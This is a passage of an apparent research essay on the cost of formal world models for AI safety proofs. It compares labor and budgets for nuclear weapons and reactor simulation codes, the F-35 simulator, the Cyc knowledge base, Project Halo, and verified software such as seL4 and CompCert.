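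The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $910 million for Advanced Simulation and Computing, ASCI's successor. That includes $185 million for the main codes, $111 million for the physics and engineering models that go into them, and $75 million for verification and validation. More than half of the total, $486 million, is for computers and the facilities that run them.

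At $228,000 per person-year, the $185 million would pay for about 810 people to maintain the existing codes and write replacements such as MARBL, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is developing.

Experiments cost more than the simulations. The same budget request includes $1.5 billion for Assessment Science, a program that tests weapon materials and designs, and $914 million for research on fusion with lasers and other powerful machines. Assessment Science includes subcritical experiments, which subject plutonium to explosive shocks without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Checking the codes is an important purpose of this work, but not the only one. The department describes subcritical experiments as the most direct link between its laboratory physics and its records of past nuclear tests.

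Los Alamos National Laboratory's *LANL ASCI Software Engineering Requirements* (2002) describes weapons certification as a combination of precise small experiments, validated simulation and scientific judgment. If a code will guide decisions that directly affect health, safety or the environment, and no other simulation is available, the project automatically goes into the highest risk category, which has the strictest requirements for software development. An AI system whose actions all depended on a single world model would raise the same concern about relying on one simulation.

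### Reactor and radiation codes

For decades, nuclear engineers have relied on simulations when making safety decisions. Two of the best-known codes, RELAP5 from Idaho National Laboratory and TRACE from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compute how water, steam and heat move through a reactor's cooling system after an accident such as a broken pipe. MCNP, from Los Alamos, tracks simulated neutrons and other particles through matter one at a time to estimate radiation doses or check whether an arrangement of fuel could sustain a chain reaction. All three codes have roots in the 1970s or earlier.

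Labor figures are harder to find for these codes than for ASCI's. Their long histories also make total labor hard to define. TRACE, for example, combines several older codes.

The Department of Energy's Nuclear Energy Advanced Modeling and Simulation program mainly supports newer reactor codes. It received $28.5 million in 2025 and $28.6 million in 2026, and the request for 2027 is also $28.6 million. That would pay for about 125 people a year at $228,000 each. The 2027 request is less than a sixth of the request for the main weapons codes.

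Reactor regulation also offers a precedent for conservative models. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and the amount matters a great deal if the cooling fails. Appendix K of the US reactor regulations, issued in 1974, required analysts to assume 1.2 times the heat given by the industry's standard of the time. Because of this margin, an owner may have to run the reactor at lower power than it could safely handle. The method works because engineers know that more heat is more dangerous, whereas for many decisions about an economy or an ecosystem, nobody knows in advance which direction is the dangerous one.

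### The F-35 simulator

The F-35 is an American fighter aircraft whose development began in 2001. Before the Pentagon can approve full-rate production, its test office must report on how the aircraft performs in realistic conditions. A test range cannot reproduce some of those conditions, such as complex missions against modern air defenses. The program therefore needed the Joint Simulation Environment, which runs the aircraft's own mission software together with models of weapons and enemy systems.

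The Pentagon originally planned to decide on full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2012. In August 2020, the program office concluded that the simulator didn't fully represent the aircraft and that testers couldn't use it until engineers had fixed it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported this finding in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (March 2021).

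The repairs took another three years. In April 2022 the program had a list of 32 faults to fix before the simulator would meet its needs. GAO reported in May 2023 that six of them had remained as of that February. One such fault made the simulator's display lose track of certain surface-to-air missile threats under some conditions. Another let testers try only a limited set of the aircraft's capabilities.

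Fixing the known faults was one part of accreditation, the official acceptance of a simulation for a stated use. The program also had to complete verification and validation, and the test office had to agree that the simulator was ready for the 64 remaining trials. Engineers kept finding new faults during verification and validation, so nobody could confidently predict when the work would end. The test office called the August 2023 target "at risk" for this reason, according to Navy Times' *DOD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision* (2023).

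The program completed accreditation and ran the trials in September 2023, only a month after the target, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024). The test office issued a classified report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production that March, twelve years later than originally planned.

GAO told Congress in April 2022 that the delay, by then more than ten years, stemmed largely from problems with the simulator. Rising costs also contributed, as they had already forced the program to revise its plans in 2012 and push deliveries back by five or six years. The three years between the failed check in 2020 and accreditation are therefore a safer measure of the delay the simulator caused. The simulator's cost is harder to determine, because GAO divides the $442 billion estimate for acquiring the F-35 into development, procurement and construction, with no separate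 figure for the simulator.

Production continued in the meantime. By May 2023, manufacturers had delivered more than 900 aircraft, over a third of the planned total, and they had worked at or near the full rate for several years before the formal decision. The simulator was ready too late to prevent the early purchases, though it could still inform later purchases and upgrades. Something similar could happen to a formal world model if companies could deploy an AI system before the model was finished. Unless laws or commercial pressure enforced the requirement for a proof, the delay would lead companies to deploy without one.

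### How the cases compare

The table gives the range for a typical ASCI code and lists the other projects separately. The accounts above give no figures for the cells marked unknown.

| Project | Purpose | Lines of code | Person-years | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ASCI code | Help certify nuclear weapons without tests | 184,000–500,000 | 120–240 | About 8 |
| Failed Los Alamos project (probably Blanca) | Same | 200,000 | About 280 | At least 8 |
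| RELAP5 and TRACE | Simulate accidents in reactor cooling systems | Unknown | Unknown | Over 40, counting predecessors |
| MCNP | Simulate radiation and chain reactions | Unknown | Unknown | Over 40, counting predecessors |
| F-35 Joint Simulation Environment | Complete the aircraft's operational tests | Unknown | Unknown | 3 from failed check to accreditation, total unknown |

An ASCI code took perhaps a fifth of the 1,000 person-years that Easterbrook estimated for a leading climate model. Part of the difference arises because Easterbrook's figure covers twenty years of development, while Post's covers only the work until a code becomes minimally useful. The weapons teams also had several advantages that a team modeling medicine or the economy would lack.

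The physics in these codes was largely known. Post describes the requirements as fixed and well understood, after 50 to 60 years of modeling the same kind of object. A warhead or a cooling loop also has a definite list of parts, and the outside world affects it in only a few ways, which engineers can write down. The laboratories had records of real nuclear explosions and could run new experiments on individual parts, whereas economists can't rerun a financial crisis with one variable changed.

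The engineering cases were harder in other ways. Weapons designers can't test the whole system again, so they have to infer its behavior from experiments on pieces of it. Secrecy slows hiring and complicates the computing. Many processes in an explosion also affect one another strongly, and Finch failed on the problem of joining them.

The F-35 simulator had a further difficulty because its results depend on foreign air defenses, which the Pentagon doesn't control and may know only through intelligence. A conservative model could let the enemy do anything physically possible, but then few missions would look survivable. The designers therefore have to judge what opponents will do, as would anyone modeling how people might misuse or resist an AI system.

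Knowing the physics doesn't guarantee a reliable answer either. After the space shuttle Columbia launched in 2003, a team from NASA and Boeing used computer models to assess possible damage. Their misleading conclusions may have contributed to the loss of the shuttle and its crew, according to Post and Votta. They also cite studies that found about seven faults per thousand lines of Fortran. At that rate, a program of Crestone's size would contain about 2,200 faults. Formal verification could eliminate many of these faults, but it wouldn't stop an inexperienced user from setting up the problem badly.

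Post and Votta stress that testers can validate a code only for particular conditions and must then estimate how far to trust it in neighboring ones. The F-35 program needed acceptance for 64 trials of one aircraft. A world model that had to judge anything an AI system might propose would face a much wider range of cases, including untried actions for which no test data exist.

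## Hand-built knowledge bases: Cyc and later projects

Everyday life is about the largest domain that anyone has tried to model by hand. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started a project to do this, named Cyc, in 1984 and worked on it until he died in 2023. The project began inside MCC, a consortium of American technology companies, and became a separate company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994.

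Cyc's staff wrote common sense down as assertions. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. Hardly anyone publishes such facts, so the staff had to notice them before they could enter them.

### How a fact becomes an assertion

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cycorp's knowledge writers, or ontologists, read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. One example is a sentence about leading a horse into a barn while "its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if the sentence said "roof" instead of "head". To work this out, a program needs the facts that horses have heads, that barns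 don't, and that barns have roofs.

The ontologist then made each fact as general as possible while keeping it true in ordinary cases. "Horses have heads" became "animals have heads". A software tool suggested broader categories one step at a time, which helped turn "different horses don't share a leg" into "different physical objects don't share physical parts". The ontologist had to stop there, because different objects can share other things, such as an owner or a price.

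Next came the translation into CycL, Cyc's logical language. The rule "people love their children" looks like this:

$$(\forall x)(\forall y)\,\big((\text{is-a}(x, \text{Person}) \land \text{parent}(x, y)) \Rightarrow \text{loves}(x, y)\big)$$

In plain words, for any x and y, if x is a person and x is the parent of y, then x loves y.

Choosing the terms can take more thought than writing the formula. Cyc's ontologists treated the act of giving as an object in its own right so that they could attach any number of further facts to it. A term "give" with three slots, for the giver, the receiver and the gift, could represent "John gave Mary a book", but it would leave nowhere to record that this happened last August, or in a library.

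Every assertion also needs a context, which Cycorp called a microtheory. The rule that you can see people's noses but not their hearts is false during heart surgery, and in total darkness you can't see their noses either. Contexts keep such cases separate. They also keep assertions short, because all assertions in a context share the same background assumptions. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts. Picking the right one could take a trained ontologist several minutes.

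Before an assertion entered the knowledge base, somebody checked that it was true in ordinary cases, general enough and in the right context. A tool also searched for existing assertions that seemed to contradict it. A contradiction often meant that the two assertions belonged in different contexts, such as different years.

The ontologist could also test what followed from a rule. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the program has to work out whether the person is smiling. It combines the rule above with several others: a daughter is one's child, a first step is a significant accomplishment, the accomplishments of people you love make you happy, and happy people smile. It assumes that the person isn't smiling, derives a contradiction, and answers yes.

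That answer is very likely but not certain, because some parents don't love their children. Nearly every assertion in Cyc is true by default, meaning it holds unless the program finds an exception. Lenat and Marcus therefore describe the result as a strong argument, not a theorem. They also mention arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole argument would hold only about 37 percent of the time.

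Writing a world model in an exact language isn't enough for a safety proof if the model's rules have exceptions that nobody has listed. Turning Cyc into a model fit for proofs would have meant going back over its rules to state the exceptions or allow for them.

### Forty years of effort

In 1985, Lenat's team first planned to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by hand, then about 30,000 more by copying and editing similar ones. Encoding a paragraph took about one person-day, and the team expected the whole job to take 150 person-years. Like the climate modelers, the team learned what to build partly through the work itself. It realized that encyclopedias leave out what everyone already knows, and began writing down that knowledge instead.

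In 1986 Lenat forecast that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the University of Mannheim, gives the early forecast as 350 person-years. By 1995 Lenat counted about 100 person-years of work and a million handwritten axioms. Liu's 2025 history of the project, *Cyc*, puts the final totals at 2,000 person-years, $200 million and 30 million rules.

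| Source of the figures | Person-years | Assertions | Assertions per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat's 1986 forecast | At least 1,000 | At least 250,000 | 250 |
| Lenat, 1995 | 100 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| University of Mannheim, for 2017 | 1,000 | 21 million | 21,000 |
| Liu, 2025 | 2,000 | 30 million | 15,000 |

The upper end of the labor forecast was about right. But the team wrote 120 times as many assertions as the minimum Lenat had forecast, and the system still didn't do what he had hoped.

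Liu's totals work out to $100,000 per person-year and about $7 per assertion. Using that price or the rates in the table to budget for a new knowledge base would be a mistake.

One problem is that assertions differ enormously in difficulty. Writing 10,000 axioms in a working year of 2,000 hours means writing one every 12 minutes. Yet around 1990 the team estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to draw the knowledge out of people and to test and debug it. At that pace one person would write 1,500 a year. An analyst filling in forms for a terrorism database that Cycorp built could enter up to 100 assertions an hour, more than 100 times that rate, but many of those were simple facts, such as the year a group was founded.

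The assertions added to Cyc after the first million were not all handwritten in the same way. Lenat and Marcus call them hand-authored, but add that games and language software had sped up the work and that people checked each axiom before it went in, which is a different task from thinking of the rule. Lenat's 1995 count of a million also left out millions of assertions that the program had inferred and stored, and it isn't clear that every later count excluded such assertions.

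The labor figures are rough as well. Lenat and Marcus describe Cyc as a project of 50 people over four decades, which comes to exactly 2,000 person-years, so that total may not come from staff records. The Mannheim figure for 2017 is half as large, and a team of 50 could not easily have added another 1,000 person-years in the six years between then and Lenat's death. The total also includes the work of programmers who wrote reasoning software rather than assertions.

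Lenat called the exact number of assertions in Cyc a red herring. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and a single rule stated that any two were more or less separate unless one was a kind of the other. With that rule and a thousand simple ones, such as "surgeons are doctors", the team avoided writing another million like "surgeons are rarely masons". For living things, one rule about the biological classification system replaced something like a hundred million. Cost per assertion therefore has the same flaw as cost per line of code, because a team that finds a good general rule looks less productive than one that writes out every case.

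Cycorp also couldn't have finished much sooner by hiring more people. Lenat and Marcus report that total output generally fell when the company tried larger teams, because the work lost coherence and the reporting chains grew longer. If that holds for other knowledge bases, 400 people couldn't do 2,000 person-years of such work in five years. Post reached a similar conclusion about the weapons codes.

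### What the money bought

Cycorp did end up with a working system and paying customers. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, among the organizations that used Cyc to look for terrorist threats, detect insider trading or streamline databases. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a case in which Cyc identified two people as possible insider traders. An organization chart showed that they had sat next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other.

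The hospital project gives the best evidence that a large knowledge base makes it cheaper to add another domain. It was meant to let doctors search for patients by typing a question and to show them the reasoning behind each match, though doctors had to build their questions from fragments the software suggested. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, half a percent of the total, and that 95 percent of the assertions behind its answers were already in Cyc. At $7 each, the new assertions would have cost about $840,000. That would be a small price for a medical application, but the figures are Cycorp's own.

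Another project with the clinic came closer to a world model of medicine. Researchers had found many correlations between mutations and diseases, most of them noise. Cyc took a correlation and searched for a chain of causes that could explain it, for instance from a mutation to a nearby gene, then to a protein, and eventually to weakened bones. Some chains also predicted other effects, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the patient records. However, a safety proof would need to predict what a new treatment will do, which is harder than explaining an outcome that has already happened.

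Lenat had expected the first million axioms to be enough for Cyc to start collecting further knowledge by reading and learning in the mid-1990s. In 2023 people were still checking every axiom by hand. Lenat and Marcus conceded that Cyc was often not broad, deep or fast enough, and that it handled English worse than the chatbots of the time.

Liu concludes that the project failed and that there was never any evidence of general intelligence, a problem that Cycorp's secrecy made worse. According to the history's abstract, reproduced in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came. This outcome fits what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, that general methods with more computing tend to beat handwritten knowledge.

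Others judged Cyc more kindly. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called it "a magnificent experiment" but admitted that he had never managed to use it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and Lenat's co-author on the 2023 paper, argued that every young AI researcher should learn about the project. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus argued that machines still needed some way to represent common sense and reason about it, though he didn't expect anyone to use Cyc as a ready-made replacement for language models. Lenat hoped until his death that Cyc and language models could correct each other's mistakes.

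Marcus and Liu disagree less than they seem to, because Marcus was defending Cyc's goal and Liu was judging the result. It's hard to dispute that Cyc failed by the standard of Lenat's own predictions. The implications for smaller models depend on why it failed.

### Too little knowledge, weak inference, or no way to tell

Perhaps Cyc never had enough knowledge. Around 1990 the team guessed that a million assertions covered 0.1 percent of common sense, and that the program would need 10 to 50 percent before it could learn by itself. That implies 100 to 500 million assertions, which would take between 6,700 and 33,000 person-years to write at 15,000 per person-year. If the guess was right, Lenat stopped far short of the point where his idea could have worked, and no company of Cycorp's size could have reached it.

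This explanation is hard to refute because the target kept rising, and a defender can always say that the real threshold is higher. The original plan relied on a million axioms. In 1991 Lenat expected the turning point at about 10 million facts, and in 2001 he put the knowledge of a typical person at 100 million. Cyc passed two of these figures without the change he expected.

Weak inference could have held Cyc back even with enough knowledge. CycL can express almost anything people say, including beliefs about other people's beliefs, but nobody knows a fast general method for reasoning in so rich a language. By 1995 Lenat's team had given up completeness, so the program would miss some conclusions that followed from its assertions. Cyc did have a general theorem prover as a last resort, but the company quietly switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper. In a footnote to that paper,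 Lenat admits that more than a million queries in a row had timed out when they reached the prover.

Cyc instead relied on more than 1,100 specialized reasoning programs, up from 20 in 1989. One uses a precomputed table to answer questions about chains of location, such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Another balances chemical equations. When a new application ran too slowly, the staff asked human experts how they avoided the long chains of reasoning, and often wrote a new program based on the answers. Each new domain could therefore require new software as well as new assertions, and the cost per assertion doesn't separate out the cost of that software.

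Missing conclusions matter more in a system built on default rules. If an ordinary proof search runs out of time, it only fails to show that a safe action is safe. Cyc compares the arguments for and against a conclusion, so if it runs out of time before it finds an exception, it could accept something false.

Nobody had a good way to find out whether missing rules or the program's failure to reach existing ones was the worse problem, because both look the same to a user, as a wrong or missing answer. Common sense also has no clear boundary, so nobody could say what fraction of it Cyc contained. In 2016 Lenat described the system as essentially done, apart from specialist knowledge in fields such as finance and oncology, but outsiders couldn't check this. A year earlier, Marcus and his colleague Ernest Davis had complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained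 or could do. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that being a closed system may also explain Cyc's lukewarm reception outside the company.

The lack of a test seems the most important of the three for anyone planning a world model. With a good test, Cycorp could have learned by the mid-1990s whether to write more rules, improve the reasoning or stop. Because it had none, it could justify further spending for decades.

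### Seventy pages of chemistry

Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, started Project Halo in October 2002 to test how well existing methods could capture a piece of textbook science. It hired three teams, one from Cycorp, one from the company Ontoprise, and one formed jointly by the University of Texas at Austin, Boeing and the research institute SRI.

Each team had four months to encode about 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook on acids and bases, chemical equilibrium, and the quantities in chemical reactions. A chemistry professor then set an exam of 169 questions the teams had not seen, modeled on the Advanced Placement tests that American high school students take for college credit. The programs had to explain their answers in English, and three chemists graded them independently.

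UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* reports that all three graders ranked the Texas group's system first. Its answers were good enough for a 3 on the five-point scale, a score some universities accept for credit. It did badly on questions that required it to solve a problem and then reflect on its own reasoning, and the graders took off points for long-winded explanations.

Cycorp entered the contest with well over a million general assertions but didn't get the best result. This suggests that common sense helps less in a technical domain than Lenat's theory implied, at least over four months.

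Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* puts the cost of the work at about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for 70 pages. This seems to be the cost for each team, since Cycorp alone received about $700,000. At the ROMS estimate's rate of $228,000 per person-year, that would pay for about three person-years, or nine people for four months.

At the same price per page, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million and take about 44 person-years. A government program could afford that, but the resulting system would perform only at the level of a passing grade, and the cost per page might change. Vulcan had picked topics with clear definitions and exact calculations, whereas much of a medical textbook describes tendencies and exceptions. Later chapters also depend on earlier ones, which could make each new page cheaper to add or harder to fit in.

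Vulcan tried to lower the price in the project's next phase by paying for AURA, software that let experts in physics, chemistry and biology enter knowledge themselves and rely less on specialists in logic.

### What a single statement costs

Heiko Paulheim, a computer scientist at Mannheim, tried to compare costs across knowledge graphs, which store simple facts as triples of two things and the relation between them, such as "Paris, capital of, France". For Cyc, he could divide a known budget by a known number of assertions. The Mannheim slides give $120 million and 21 million assertions, or $5.71 per assertion. Other projects have no known budget. *Great Innovative Idea* (Wright, 2018) explains that Paulheim worked out their costs using research on what it cost to write Wikipedia and estimates of software development effort.

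Paulheim estimated that a statement costs roughly $2 to $6 when people enter it by hand, and 1 to 15 cents when software extracts it from existing text or tables. He expected and hoped that people would question his assumptions at every step. The largest difficulty with the comparison is that the statements are of different kinds. Software can copy a city's population from a Wikipedia page for a fraction of a cent because somebody already wrote it there. The rule that people love their children is more useful to a reasoning program but doesn't appear in any table.

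Halo shows how misleading the average cost per assertion can be. At $7 per assertion, the $10,000 spent on each page of chemistry would buy more than 1,400 assertions, surely more than a page needs. Most of the money must have gone into analyzing the subject, writing problem-solving methods, and getting the system to explain its answers. A budget for a world model that has to pass a test should start from figures like Halo's.

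SNOMED CT is a large medical knowledge base with a clear boundary. It is the vocabulary that hospitals in many countries use to record diagnoses and procedures. The cost of building it is hard to total because it came from a 2002 merger of an American and a British terminology, each with years of work behind it. It contains hundreds of thousands of concepts and uses a description logic, a language restricted so that a program can work out every consequence in reasonable time. SNOMED CT thus avoids the weak inference that troubled Cyc, but it can express much less. It can define viral pneumonia as a pneumonia caused by a virus, and a program can then classify the disease under both pneumonia and viral disease. But it isn't a world model, because somebody would still have to write the rules for predicting whether a patient with viral pneumonia will recover after a given treatment.

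## What proof and validation add to the cost

People used the results of climate models, weapons codes and Cyc without a proof of what these systems would predict. Anyone basing a safety proof on such a model would also have to prove statements about the model and any program the proof relies on, and validate the model for the decision at hand. The best records of proof labor come from small programs and those of validation from large simulations and nuclear plants, so no single project provides figures for both.

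### seL4, a proof about 8,700 lines

The best-documented large proof about software concerns seL4, an operating system kernel from the Australian research center NICTA. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs separate from one another, so a fault in it can expose everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved as many functions as they could out of the kernel, which left about 8,700 lines of C.

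In July 2009 the team completed a proof that the C code does only what a written specification allows. They used Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each step of an argument supplied by people. The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification defines what each operation does, an executable specification adds data structures and algorithms, and the C code adds low-level detail.

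*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that linking the two specifications took 8 person-years and linking the C code to them took about 3. About 80 percent of the work on the specifications went into invariants, which are facts that stay true whatever the kernel does. One example is that a reference to a thread always points to a thread. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so adding an operation means more work on all of them.

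The project's own accounts divide the labor as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications and correctness proof for seL4 itself | 11.5 |
| Proof of a faster route for messages | 0.4 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Proof that the compiled program matches the C code | 2 |
| A language for describing system configurations, with its proof | 2 |

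The correctness proof took about nine times as much labor as the kernel, or five times as much if the work on reusable tools is excluded. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take only 6 person-years. Kernel and proof together would then take about twice as much labor as an ordinary kernel of that size, which a formula based on line count estimates at 4 person-years. The actual kernel and proof took nearly six times that 4-person-year estimate.

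Published figures for seL4 differ because people count different things. Many papers quote 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Heiser (2025), in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, objects that the 200,000 lines include software-generated proofs and that people wrote only 165,000. The website of Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, gives about 25 person-years for everything, including design and documentation. The team's first paper also misprinted an industry cost figure for high-assurance software as $10,000 a line instead of $1,000, which is still well above the $362 a line that the team calculated for seL4.

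Student projects and an early port had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the proof of that code began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but a lot of them could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

The team also assumed that 1,200 lines of startup code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct, and that the hardware behaved as their model described. That model omits the processor's caches and the unit that translates memory addresses. It also omits time, so the proof can't rule out an attacker who learns secrets by measuring how long operations take. At first the team also trusted the compiler, and removing that assumption took the 2 person-years shown in the table. A proof about medicine or the climate would need similar assumptions about patients or clouds, and no comparable project could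 remove them.

### Compilers and helicopters

CompCert is a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a proof that the translation preserves a program's meaning, so safety properties proved about the C code also hold for the compiled version.

CompCert took less labor than seL4, even after it grew. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) lists CompCert at 42,000 lines of program and proof and 3 person-years. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) lists 50,000 lines and 4 person-years, and the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* lists about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years as of 2018.

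Dividing lines by labor for several verified systems gives fairly similar rates:

| System | Lines of proof, or of code and proof | Person-years | Lines per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 165,000 (proof only) | 11 | 15,000 |
| CompCert, 2018 | 100,000 | 6 | 17,000 |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 20,500 | 1 | 20,500 |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 | Under 5 | Over 4,800 |
| Nucleus garbage collector | 6,000 | 0.75 | 8,000 |
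| Quark web browser | 5,500 | 0.5 | 11,000 |

The amount of proof that a system needs varies much more. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why seL4 needed so much. First, specifying a kernel's correct behavior takes thousands of lines, while one sentence is enough for a compiler. Second, a compiler works in separate passes, more than ten in CompCert, and each can have its own proof, whereas nearly every part of a microkernel depends on every other part.

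A team can cover more code when it proves less about it, as HACMS did. This program of the American defense research agency DARPA aimed to protect vehicles from remote attack. At the start, professional hackers took over a commercial quadcopter in flight. After 16 months, the program's researchers delivered a version with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The hackers tried for six weeks to break into it and failed, even though they had the source code.

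The researchers did this partly by designing a programming language that produces only memory-safe code, which rules out a large class of attacks without a separate proof for each program. They also proved that the quadcopter drops any message without valid credentials, and that every valid message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller. These properties don't guarantee that the autopilot flies well, which would have been much harder to specify and prove.

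The program later ran unverified camera software in a sealed compartment on top of seL4. The hackers received full control of that compartment and still couldn't disturb the flight. Boeing configured an unmanned helicopter in a similar way. Fisher and colleagues give no labor total for HACMS, but they conclude that most code doesn't need verifying if a small verified part can isolate the rest. The same approach could help with a world model if a proof depended on only a few of the model's properties.

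### From thousands of lines to a million

The simplest way to price a larger proof is to scale up from seL4. At 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, a million lines would take

$$20 \times \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{8{,}700} \approx 2{,}300 \text{ person-years.}$$

That result is more than twice Easterbrook's estimate for developing a leading climate model. The result falls to about 1,260 person-years if we count only the 11 person-years specific to seL4, and to about 690 if we use the 6 that the team expected a repeat to take.

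The team's own data suggest that proof effort doesn't grow in a straight line. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, summarize three studies. Across the kernel's operations, the length of the specification rose in proportion to the length of the code. Labor rose in proportion to the length of the proof. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, in *Productivity for proof engineering*, gathered data on that relationship from nine projects. But the length of a proof rose with the square of the size of the statement it proved. Together these results suggest that code twice as long takes about four times as much labor to verify. Scaled that way, a million lines would take

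$$20 \times \left(\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{8{,}700}\right)^2 \approx 264{,}000 \text{ person-years.}$$

This estimate is a guess rather than a forecast, because it combines three studies that measured somewhat different things. In a later study of roughly 200 collections of proofs, the square law fit well in only about 50, though software proofs were prominent among those. That study also had to adjust the size of each statement by leaving out definitions that its proof never used.

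Engineers would also divide the work. Under the square law, splitting a specification into *k* equal, independent modules makes the total effort *k* times smaller. A million lines in 115 modules, each about the size of seL4, would take 2,300 person-years, the same as the straight-line estimate. Using that estimate therefore amounts to assuming that the model can be split into 115 independent modules. A thousand modules of a thousand lines each would take only 264 person-years in total. Heiser, who makes the argument for modules, calls it vastly oversimplified, because the modules' specifications add up to more than the original and somebody has to prove that the modules work together.

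A climate model would probably be harder than a compiler to divide into parts that can be proved separately. Its ocean, air and ice exchange heat and water at every step, so a statement such as "the model creates no energy" involves all of them. Computers also only approximate the equations of motion, and a proof would have to show that the resulting error stays within a limit over millions of steps. Many cloud and rainfall formulas have no specification apart from the code. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify existing code at all, because it is easier to develop a program and its proof together. For these reasons, 2,300 person-years looks too low for a full proof about an existing climate model.

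Other factors could reduce the labor. A formal world model could be much shorter than a simulation program, since it doesn't need code for reading files, saving results or running efficiently on a supercomputer. The team might need to prove only weak properties, as in HACMS, or to build only a conservative model with few details. Automatic provers can also do part of the work. Heiser's comparison of six systems suggests very roughly that these provers cut the size of proofs by a factor of five, though he doubted in 2025 that they would soon handle anything as complex as seL4. AI systems now write proofs too, which changes the labor more than any of these other factors.

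Once a correctness proof exists, further proofs can also take less work. The seL4 team proved that programs can't change data without permission by reasoning about the abstract specification, and the earlier proof ensured that the result also held for the code. That took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what they estimated for a direct proof about the code. If a world model supports many safety decisions, the initial work on it could be spread across them in the same way.

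Any estimate based on lines of code also leaves out how much the specification requires. Heiser's example is a program that sorts numbers. If the specification requires only a list of the right length in ascending order, a program that ignores its input and prints 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass, and the proof would be short. Requiring every number in the output to come from the input rules out that program but still allows [0, 0, 1] as the answer to [1, 0, 1]. A complete specification must also require each number to occur as often in the output as in the input, which makes the proof harder although the code is the same. A safety proof that took little work may therefore have a weak specification.

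### When the code changes

The seL4 team keeps all its proofs in a suite that a computer rechecks after every change. The suite shows which proofs have broken, but in the period that the 2014 paper covers, people had to repair them. The cost depended on how many invariants a change disturbed more than on how many lines it touched:

| Change to seL4 | Work to make the change | Work to repair the proof |
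|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | About a day | 2 to 3 days |
| New operation that combines existing ones | 1 day | About a week at most |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Unknown | About 1 person-year |

Adding reply permissions changed less than 5 percent of the code, but repairing the proof took 17 percent as much effort as the original proof. The new feature broke some of the strict conditions that the older operations for creating and deleting permissions relied on. The team did avoid one common kind of maintenance, since a verified kernel needs no bug fixes to its code as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

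By 2017 the proofs had grown to over 600,000 lines as the team added security properties, features and support for new hardware. A climate model would change more often. The Met Office's Unified Model was growing by about 6 percent a year when it reached a million lines. If each year's changes disrupted a 2,300 person-year proof as much as the reply permissions did, repairs would take about 390 person-years annually. Most new code would surely do less damage, but a large model that scientists keep revising could still need a permanent staff of proof engineers.

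### Why a proof can't validate a model

The water tank could flood despite a correct proof, because the proof assumed a limit on inflow. Engineers could derive some assumptions from deeper physical laws, as in Level 4 of the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues, but they would then have to assume those laws and the starting conditions, so someone would still have to measure something eventually.

In 2011 a team led by the computer scientist John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert's unverified code and its model of the hardware. The team spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong translations by the verified part and found none. The proof had worked, but the compiler could still go wrong where Leroy had assumed something false. False assumptions are harder to avoid in a model of a patient or an economy, because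 both are far harder to describe than computer hardware.

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses the same problem for self-driving cars. Engineers can build a trustworthy guard that checks each proposed maneuver against a model of the road. But if machine learning builds that model from camera images, nobody can guarantee that the model is accurate. One solution is a simpler guard with its own simple model, such as an automatic braking system with a radar and a few equations of motion. Engineers can validate this guard well for a narrow purpose, such as avoiding forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. However, it brakes unnecessarily, which can cause a rear-end crash.

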